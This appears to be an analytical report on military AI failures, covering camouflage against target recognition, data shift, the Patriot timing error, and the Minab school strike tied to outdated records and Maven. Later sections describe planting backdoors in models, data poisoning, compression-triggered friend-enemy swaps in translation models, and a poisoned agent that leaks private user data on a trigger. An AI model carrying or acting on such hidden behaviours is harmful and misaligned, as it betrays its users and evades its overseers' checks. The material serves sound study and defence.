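Snow can change how targets look to a model, but an enemy can also change their appearance on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. CSIS found that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided that developers keep updating it with battlefield data. Both accounts could be right if success depends on whether the training pictures included that camouflage, but neither comes with a published test.

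Russia has painted stripes on trucks, a cheap way to make them harder for a model to recognise. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the classifier learned from, although a person can still recognise it easily. Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the model, and then the Russians could change the pattern. A truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the stripes help. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described a similar trick, saying that many vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

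Developers could try to make a model less sensitive to paint and clutter, but Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warns that a model that has learned to find military buses could then extend that category to school buses. The more variation a model accepts in military vehicles, the more civilian vehicles it may mistake for them.

### Tests on later data and new sites

Studies outside the military measure the effects of time and place more carefully. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) tested models that assign sensor readings taken underground to one of 95 location classes. The score for each class is the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct, and these scores are averaged over the classes. For one set of input features, the median score fell from 0.656 on data from the original training campaign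 to 0.187 on data collected up to nearly three years later.

About half of this fall comes from the scoring method. The later data contained no examples of 53 of the 95 classes, and a class that never occurs always scores zero. The score over the other 42 classes is about 0.42. Counting an answer as correct if it named the stretch next to the right one recovered another 21 points. Even so, in the two setups examined most closely, nearly half of the answers were more than one stretch away from the true location, so a vehicle navigating by them would often be badly lost.

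Some data shifts do little harm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classification model on tissue images from two new sites. Both sets of images differed greatly from those at the original site, but the model lost much of its accuracy on only one. According to the researchers, a shift does damage when it pushes images towards the boundary between two classes, where small differences change the answer. A data shift alarm is therefore a reason to check a model's answers, but it does not prove that they are wrong.

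For drones, such an alarm also has to be fast. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods for aerial and satellite images by how well and how quickly they detect a shift. It also cites benchmarks in which even large models built for this imagery were robust to some shifts but not others.

Replacing cameras with radar would not solve the problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises objects in radar images, lists new target types, unseen imaging conditions and different sensors among the challenges such software must still learn to handle.

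### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Ordinary software can also fail when the conditions of its use change. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to a small error in how the system calculated time.

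The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the army kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

To track a missile, the Patriot predicted where it would be next and processed radar signals only from that area. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer in effect multiplied it by 0.1. That number has endless digits in binary, and the computer could keep only 24 bits, so each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error came to 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated that this moved the search area 687 metres away from where it should have been.

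On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud strike at Dhahran, the army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and it received the corrected software the next day.

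The Patriot contained no learned model, and its fault differed from those of a neural network. The error grew at a steady, predictable rate while the computer ran, and a restart removed it. By contrast, no formula predicts when a detector will fail the first time it is used in snow, and restarting it does not help. The organisational failures apply more closely to learned models. Officials misjudged how soldiers were using the system, sent a warning too vague to act on, and finished a repair that then spent days in transit. They also had little data of their own because American commanders feared that recording equipment might shut the system down, while the Israelis, who did use recorders, found the fault.

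### What retraining can fix

Maven's recovery in Ukraine is good evidence that retraining can work, but it is less clear how quickly. Manson describes contractors retraining algorithms overnight, but also says the recovery took time. Kraus reports that American troops were frequently passing on possible targets by May 2022, about three months after the invasion. A training run may take only a night, but somebody first has to collect and label the images. An army that depends on recognition software in the opening days of a war may not have time to collect and label them.

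Labels are often the main constraint. According to The Economist, a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The project first used military volunteers, whose labels were inconsistent and who sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures. The US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Sometimes the data itself is missing. When the team wanted to detect submarines, it found that the navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

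Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the Ukraine conflict to train AI for drones. At 30 frames a second, that is 54 billion frames, far more than people could label by hand. If developers let an old model label them, the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. Even an archive this large cannot show camouflage that the enemy has not used yet.

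If the only change is that targets have become rarer, raising the alarm threshold or warning crews that most alarms are now false may be safer than retraining the model. Retraining can introduce new errors, and the retrained model must be tested again.

Retraining cannot always fix a concept shift. If soldiers and civilians drive the same type of van, training a model on a million labelled pictures of it will not teach the model to tell the two groups apart, because the pictures don't show the difference.

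## What did the Minab school strike show about old data in a newer system?

Targeting software also relies on stored records, which go out of date when the places they describe change. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the site as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about a decade. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, was using Maven to plan its attacks.

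The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders know the cause mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg's journalists have given the fullest accounts. The Los Angeles Times ran their June 2026 story as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and The New Indian Express summarises their longer September investigation. Both stories may draw on the same officials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

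The evidence suggests that the United States was to blame for the strike, although President Trump has said he does not think so. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, weapons experts judged that fragments in photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to operate.

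### A naval base becomes a school

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building inside the base. By 2016, a fence separated the two. Just Security reports that in those years the watchtowers also disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls became blue and pink. The school had also been online for years. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, adds that pictures from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard.

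Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date it to about 2019. But commercial pictures from 2018 already showed a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Old imagery may therefore not explain the whole error, since someone also had to examine the pictures closely enough to doubt the target record.

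The Los Angeles Times reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the same building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

### MIDB and MARS

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), holds basic intelligence on military sites, forces and population centres around the world. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In 2020, Congress's audit office called it "unable to meet current needs", but it is still the authoritative source under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026.

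MIDB is also the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Checking a target against the no-strike list is therefore less independent than it looks. If MIDB classifies a school as a barracks, the school is probably missing from the no-strike list too, so the check would not reveal the mistake.

The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. Both are in use, but the full changeover is years behind schedule. Importing an old entry into a new database would not correct it. The database would also need a connection to the tools in which analysts record what they see, and at least two of those tools have historically had no link to the official database.

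Updating records also takes a lot of labour. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the United States began updating several thousand outdated targets there. Updating the critical ones alone took more than a year, even with new satellite imagery.

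### A thousand targets in a day

According to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets before the attack on Iran. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Analysts could not update every record in time. Harici reports that they started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces. Fixed sites came later, and the record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old. This order made sense for tracking missile launchers, which may move within an hour. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, so a missile guided by an outdated record will still hit it.

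The databases warned users when records needed updating. A target with such a warning could be added to the strike list only if a senior officer approved it. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that two sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

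Bloomberg's sources give a slightly different account, in which intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site and stayed highly confident that it was military. Both accounts can be true, because a warning that a record is old does not show that the record is wrong, and officers who saw the same warning on many records may have learned to discount it.

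Five groups of reviewers are a weaker safeguard if they all start from the same database entry. If each independently missed a wrong classification one time in five, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but reviewers who rely on the same entry don't make independent errors. A lawyer who reads that a building is a barracks can check whether attacking a barracks is lawful, but has little reason to ask whether the building is a school.

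Other staff might have questioned whether the site was a military target. Civilian-harm teams help write no-strike lists and check that targets are military (Michigan Public, 2026). Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

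### How Maven could add authority to an old record

Maven could quickly show planners a target even if the record behind it was wrong. Just Security argues that if Maven took in old target codes without verifying them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

This could happen without any fault in the software. Because Maven draws on so many data sources, a planner who sees a target on its map may assume that the system has checked the entry against the other sources. Some of Central Command's staff did expect Maven to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to The New Indian Express. Reviewers who believe that a computer has already checked the facts may check less, and the target can then get less scrutiny than it would have in a paper-based review.

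### The strike and the dead

Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* gives a timeline of the morning of the strike. News of bombs falling on Tehran came at about 9:40, and teachers began telephoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some parents had already picked up their children, and others were still on their way.

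Just Security reports three missile strikes on the school compound, and Zee News reports two Tomahawks. The Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

Death tolls also differ. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the research group Airwars identifies 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimates a total of 157 to 168. Some accounts of Iranian state media give 168 as the total, while others give 168 as the number of children and add 14 adults. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable minimum because it is based on named individuals.

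### Who or what was at fault?

Within days of the strike, people suspected that AI was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human error instead. They said the base had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, so nobody needed AI to find it. In their view, people failed to notice changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

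That argument is persuasive about where the error began, but less so about what AI would have done. A program can search the internet only if somebody sets it up to, and no public account describes anyone running such a search on this target. Albergotti's article also appeared six months before Bloomberg's investigation, which added details about what staff expected of Maven.

Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story. This is consistent with the view of officials who blame people, because relying too much on software is a human mistake. The disagreement is over whether the reviewers would have caught the error without Maven, which no published evidence settles. The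 military could make this kind of error long before Maven existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map.

Maven's speed may have contributed to the strike even if its contents did not. Without Maven, planners might have approved fewer targets or spent longer on each. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian casualties like these often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make such errors happen faster.

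Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing points to a failure of its software. It appears to be right about the software, because the entry was wrong before Maven received it and no report describes a malfunction. But Palantir does not explain in its statement why some users expected Maven to find such deficiencies, or say whether anyone had told them it would not.

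No public report shows that a model chose the school by itself. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports do not specify whether the school or the base was among them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Maven may therefore have raised the site's priority even if people had added it to the target list years earlier.

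### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report, says the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more open-source information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

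A check of this kind might well have caught the error at Minab, where the fence, the pitch and the school's online presence were all public. It would help less with a site that looks military from above and has no website.

Even after the changes, Maven cannot correct the official records, so if it flags a school, someone must update MIDB separately. Otherwise the old entry remains for the next planner, who may be using a different tool. The analyst's 2019 remark failed for the same reason.

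Officers can also override a new warning, as they did the old ones. If five of 1,000 targets were wrongly classified, and the software flagged four of them along with 5% of the correctly classified ones, it would produce about 54 flags, of which only about one in 14 would be right. The software would still help, because checking 54 sites is far easier than checking 1,000. But commanders in a hurry could come to dismiss the flags as false alarms. The tighter refresh procedures may matter more than the software, if commanders cannot waive them when time is short. Central Command does not appear to have published how often the new checks stop a strike.

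Lewis considers checking the results afterwards most important, and in this case the record is poor. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace it. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings from the inquiry's interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. An Air Force general from outside the command submitted the inquiry's report in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that it was still unpublished. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

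### An old record and an old model

The missile seems to have worked. Officers at Central Command created its target coordinates from outdated intelligence, and no public account blames its guidance. An analyst with access could have corrected the entry in MIDB without changing any model. Retraining Maven's vision models would have left that entry as it was. An old model on board a missile has no such entry to correct, because its errors come from weights that nobody can read like a record. Minab is strong evidence about outdated records in a decision-support system, but it is little help in estimating how often legacy models inside weapons fail.

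## Can a reused model carry a hidden fault into a weapon?

Some faults are in a model from the start. Researchers have built many models that pass ordinary tests but contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A vehicle detector with a backdoor might find tanks reliably but ignore any tank that carries a certain marking. No public report appears to describe a backdoor in a fielded weapon, so the evidence comes from laboratory models, most of them unrelated to weapons.

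### How a fault gets in

Training data is the best-studied route for putting a hidden fault into a model. An attacker can add or change training examples so that the model learns a false connection along with its real task, which researchers call poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research on poisoned images that look normal even when someone checks them one by one. It also notes that the images in some large public datasets are hosted on many different websites, whose addresses can lapse and pass to new owners. A developer may then download different pictures from the ones the dataset's makers checked.

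Armed forces cannot easily avoid untrusted data and models. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper led by Norway's defence research institute, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues explain that a force without enough good labelled data may have to train on open data or adapt an existing model, even though it must expect a capable enemy to tamper with both.

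Pretrained weights can also carry a fault, since whoever publishes them can alter them first. The model file is a separate risk because some formats can hold program code, which may run when a developer opens the file. Reese and colleagues report that malicious files of this kind have turned up in a public model repository. The danger was the code these files could run on a developer's computer, and they had no hidden triggers. The researchers also ran backdoor detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. That is reassuring, though the detectors miss some backdoors.

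Compression changes nearly every weight slightly, which can create an error or expose an existing one. Heat, radiation or a bad chip can also change a weight by flipping a bit in memory. In a common 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. An error that large will often ruin the model's output in an obvious way, but a smaller one may affect only close decisions, such as whether a distant vehicle is a truck or a bus.

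A model can develop a hidden fault without an attacker by learning a shortcut from data no one has tampered with, such as relying on grass to identify cows. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that an adversary who discovers one can exploit it like a planted backdoor.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test measures how often a model is wrong on a set of test images. Suppose a share r of the images contain the trigger, and the model is wrong on a share e of normal images and a share b of images with the trigger. The measured error is (1 − r)e + rb. If no test image contains the trigger, r is zero and the measured error is e, even if the backdoor works every time.

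A few test images that contain the trigger by chance would barely help testers detect the fault. If the error rate is 5% without the trigger (e) and 100% with it (b), and one image in 10,000 contains the trigger, the measured error rises from 5% to about 5.01%. In battle, an enemy who knows the trigger could put it on every vehicle, and the error rate on those vehicles would approach 100%.

Testers cannot add the trigger to their images because they don't know what it is. It may not even look odd, since in some experiments the trigger was an ordinary feature of a scene, such as a red car.

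A buyer who compares models only by how many tasks they complete may prefer a compromised one. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to complete tasks with software tools. One model completed 23% of its tasks before this training and 44% afterwards, although 5% of the training examples were poisoned. After the training, it also sent private user data to an outside server in every test that contained the trigger.

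### What the TrojAI programme found

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI aimed to detect backdoors in finished models without access to their original training. People who download a model or buy one from a contractor usually lack that access.

The US standards institute, NIST, and partner laboratories built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, found objects in pictures, processed text, controlled simulated agents or spotted malicious software, and the largest had 9 billion weights. In each round, research teams developed a detector using a set of models and a key showing which ones had backdoors. They submitted the detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, so they could not look for the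 backdoors by hand.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities. It is quick and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model switch to a suspicious answer. It needs far more computing but worked better than weight analysis on larger models.

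The programme scored detectors by how often they would rate a model with a backdoor as more suspicious than one without. A score of 0.9 means 90% of the time, and guessing scores 0.5. The report lists trigger inversion results for 17 rounds. The best score was at least 0.91 in 15 of them, and the lowest best score was 0.71, for models that analyse network traffic. In the two rounds on object detection, the task closest to a drone's target recognition, the best scores were 0.96 and 0.93. The best score for language models was a perfect 1.00, but that test set contained only 12 models.

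These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. In some rounds the teams had more than 1,000 sample models to learn from, whereas a drone maker may have a single downloaded file. Several image detectors that had done well in their own round did poorly when testers ran them on models from other rounds, although one group's submissions became more general over time. Detectors also raised false alarms over natural trojans and ordinary errors.

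Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find, and an enemy with many vehicles could still benefit from one that hides only some of them. On models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 points when the backdoors were less reliable. But the four leading language-model detectors all had perfect scores until testers tried them on another 12 models, where the worst fell to about the level of guessing.

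Attempts to remove backdoors had mixed results. One method, tested on traffic-sign classifiers, cut the backdoor's success rate to 7% while accuracy on normal images stayed at 96%. A cruder method, which deletes suspicious weights, reduced accuracy to only 51% in models that had never contained a backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

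They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to attack and test models before critical use. They also advise combining several protections, including careful choice of data, checks on where models come from, input filters and continuous monitoring. This advice is sensible because no detector worked everywhere, but input filters and monitoring are much easier to run on a server than on a drone that has lost its link.

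### Faults that appear after compression

A developer may test a full-size model and then compress it to fit a small computer. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) showed that a planted behaviour can stay dormant until the model is compressed. Compression triggers the behaviour, so the enemy does not need to show the model a special marking or phrase.

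The researchers had two public translation models translate invented military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. They counted how often the models swapped friend and enemy, for example by turning "hostile" into "friendly".

| Model | Swaps at full size | Swaps with 8-bit weights | Swaps with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100 | 0% | 83% | 85% |

A model can be harmless at full size but harmful once compressed, because compression rounds its weights. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-size models therefore compress to the same model, and a harmless one can have the same compressed version as a harmful one. Testing the full-size model is not enough to establish how the compressed version will behave.

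The experiment used language models and no live military system, so it does not show that a compressed vehicle detector would fail the same way. The messages came from templates, which may have made the swaps easier to learn. Preparing the models also lowered their translation quality by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, even at full size, and a strict buyer might have noticed the drop.

The effect also depended on the compression method. In a separate test, the researchers prepared both models for 8-bit compression and then compressed them in other ways. M2M100's swaps fell from 86% to about 5% with one 4-bit method. NLLB-200's fell from 84% to 46% with that method and to 5% with two others. An outsider who must guess how a weapon maker will compress a model is therefore less likely to succeed than an insider who knows. Changing the method might disable such a fault, but it is not a dependable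 defence.

The model a weapon maker tests may not be the model it deploys, so a drone maker should test the final compressed file on the drone's own chip. In one respect this fault is easier to catch than an ordinary backdoor, because after compression it appears on normal inputs. Dardini and colleagues note that comparing the outputs of the full-size and compressed versions could expose it.

### Does training on clean data remove a backdoor?

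A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own trusted pictures may not remove harmful behaviour planted in it. Boisvert and colleagues deliberately compromised language models, then trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The planted behaviour still worked more than 90% of the time in tests with software tools and 100% in tests with websites. The further training did have an effect, since the models at first became better at their proper tasks.

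Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not penalise the model's response to it. The team saw the same pattern when it rewarded a compromised model for completing tasks. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, but the rate of the planted behaviour stayed at nearly 100%.

These were severe cases because the starting models had learned from data in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned. A backdoor learned from fewer poisoned examples might fade sooner. The models were also language agents, which differ from image detectors in design and training. But Reese and colleagues cite an early study of image classifiers, including one for traffic signs, in which backdoors survived when the researchers adapted a model to a new task. Fine-tuning a model on clean data is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

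Training or editing aimed at a known backdoor can work better. Høyheim and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small model that detects attacks on computer networks. They found the input it used and cut the connections it worked through, while keeping the model's normal performance. But their method needs data that contains the trigger. A force that trained its model on a poisoned dataset and kept a copy has this data, but one that downloaded only the finished weights usually does not.

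### Deceptions that work on related models

An enemy can also fool a model that contains no backdoor, by designing a paint pattern or an object that the model misreads. Some of these deceptions work on many models. Related vision models are likely to share weaknesses, because two detectors fine-tuned from the same weights start with the same ways of picking out edges, textures and shapes. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker make a broader claim. They cite research on attacks that transfer between language models, and say that someone can always construct an attack that works on all existing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. That claim is too broad to use for predicting how drones will behave.

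Suppose a paint pattern hides a truck from each of two detectors 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss the truck 9% of the time. If they always fail on the same images, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second detector adds no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason.

AI models with shared origins are common in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian developers and the makers of Russia's V2U both reportedly use versions of YOLO, and many Ukrainian companies train their models on the same video frames from the government. Either army can download a public version of YOLO and test camouflage against it before painting any trucks. The test costs almost nothing, though a pattern that works on the public version may fail on a fine-tuned one.

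### What a captured weapon reveals

A drone that crashes without exploding can give the enemy a copy of its model. Ukraine, for example, has recovered several V2U drones. With a working copy, engineers can test the model on thousands of images of disguised vehicles and see which ones it misses. They can also learn from what distance it recognises a vehicle and which classes it confuses.

Extracting the weights makes this work faster, but it is not always necessary. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks in which an adversary collects a model's outputs and trains an imitation on them. An adversary has few chances to observe the output of a drone in flight, but can run any number of images through a captured one.

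Encryption can slow down someone trying to extract the model from a drone. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so a person who has the hardware may be able to get both the key and the readable weights. Designers can store the key in a protected chip or have the drone erase it when someone opens the case, but these protections add cost, and some makers of cheap drones will probably leave them out.

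A captured drone is more useful to an enemy if it runs a legacy model. When the same model file stays in service for three years, what the enemy learns from a single intact drone could still apply throughout that time, including to other products built on the same weights. The enemy would have to keep capturing drones to stay up to date if the manufacturer replaced the model every month.

### Are commercial foundation models fit for targeting?

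Khlaaf and colleagues argue that these risks make commercial foundation models unfit for military targeting. Such models lack a full history, so nobody can rule out that one of the many people who label examples or rate answers introduced a fault, by accident or on purpose. Fine-tuning and filters added later may not help, because attackers can find ways around them. Khlaaf and colleagues write that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. They also quote Jane Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

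The case for commercial models is that they are better tested and quicker to repair. Millions of people use them every day and report failures, and a large developer can correct a fault and release a new version within weeks. A model that only one army uses has far fewer testers and less data. CSIS found that Russia's most successful AI work takes place in firms with both civilian and military customers, which supports this view. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves accept that a model built only for the military could still be inaccurate and leak information through its outputs.

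The two sides are partly talking about different faults. Heavy civilian use is good at exposing accidental errors, such as failure in fog, but it is unlikely to expose a backdoor whose trigger appears only on a battlefield, because no civilian user would show the model that trigger. Quick repair also helps Maven far more than it helps drones already in storage.

The objection is also stronger for large language models than for small vision models. Nobody can examine everything a chatbot learned from, but a manufacturer could train a vehicle detector from scratch on pictures whose source it knows. This would cost more than starting from public weights, and the result might be less accurate if the manufacturer has few pictures. For a model that steers a weapon without review, the extra cost may be worth it.

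### Signed files, scans and independent data

A digital signature lets a device check that a model file is exactly the one its developer approved. This protects against someone swapping the file on the way to the factory and against accidental damage to the stored weights. It cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the developer signed it. An old, flawed version also keeps its valid signature, so the device needs a separate rule to stop anyone from reinstalling it.

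Scanning can catch some backdoors in models that pass a signature check, but when backdoors are rare, most alarms are false, as they are when targets are rare. A scanner might flag 90% of models with backdoors and 10% of clean ones. In a test like TrojAI's, where half of the models have backdoors, nine out of ten models it flags would have one. If only one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 flagged models would. A developer could reject every flagged model, which is reasonable if there are plenty of alternatives.

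The tools that Boisvert and colleagues tried performed worse. One tool that monitors a model's internal activity detected every malicious case but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one test and all of them in another. Four tools that screen training data mostly missed the poisoned examples, although one caught 69% of them in one dataset without a false alarm. The examples it missed could still have been enough to plant the backdoor.

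Independent test data is more useful against honest mistakes than against sabotage. If a second team photographs and labels its own test vehicles, its pictures can expose wrong labels or shortcuts in a shared dataset, but they are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. A second model with different weights and training data can help detect a backdoor, because it should not share the fault and the operator could treat a disagreement between the two models as a warning. But a small drone may not have the computing power to run both, and two detectors from different companies may still be built from the same public model.

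### Records of origin and the Pentagon's new instruction

A record of origin lists where a model's weights and data came from and what developers did to them. It can show where else a fault may be, though it does not prevent one. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular public detector, an army with good records could identify every weapon that uses a model derived from it. Without those records, the army would have to ask each supplier, and some might not know.

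In September 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) adopted new software rules in an instruction titled *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). The instruction covers nearly all of the department's software, including national security systems, but excludes early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. It requires developers to give priority to existing software, open-source software and commercial products before they create or buy something new. It also contains procedures for checking the origin and integrity of software components.

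The rule on AI records is narrow. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it requires teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". For example, if a programmer uses a language model to write part of a drone's flight software, the team must record which model it was. People must also review and approve any AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security.

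The requirement to record AI tools covers those used to write or test software. A target-recognition model that a contractor installs in a missile is part of the product, so the requirement does not cover it unless someone also used it for that work. The instruction's general rules on software components may apply to the model, but a list that gives its name and version would not be enough to trace a hidden fault. Investigators would also need to know which public weights the developers started from, which pictures they added, how they compressed the result, and which weapons received the final file.

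## What can go wrong when a backup model stays connected?

Jammed radio links are one reason to put a backup model on a drone. The Intercept (2024) reported that Russian jamming in Ukraine has driven a shift to drones that can continue without their operator. Computer failures are another reason. For example, a failed update can leave a drone with a model file that will not start, but the drone can return to the previous version if it still has a copy.

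An older version can also be safer than a new one, because its users know its faults. On 6 April 2026, a prototype of the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed American combat aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off. The manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to an error in how the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, as Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design. An older autopilot might not have flown this aircraft any better, though.

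### Standby, voting and runtime assurance

In a standby arrangement, one model is in use and another is kept as a backup. A "hot" standby runs all the time on the same inputs, so it can take over within a fraction of a second. A "cold" standby has to start up first, but until then it uses almost no power or computing capacity, both of which are scarce on a small drone.

In a voting arrangement, several models run at once and a fixed rule combines their answers. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three such rules: the system reports an object if any model finds it, if at least half do, or only if all do. In a weapon, the "any" rule would miss the fewest targets but raise the most false alarms, and the "all" rule would do the reverse.

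Comparing only two programs can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the system needs a safe way to respond. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. The system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, which was safe because the crew could land without it. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red to stop the trains, but a missile in flight cannot stop safely.

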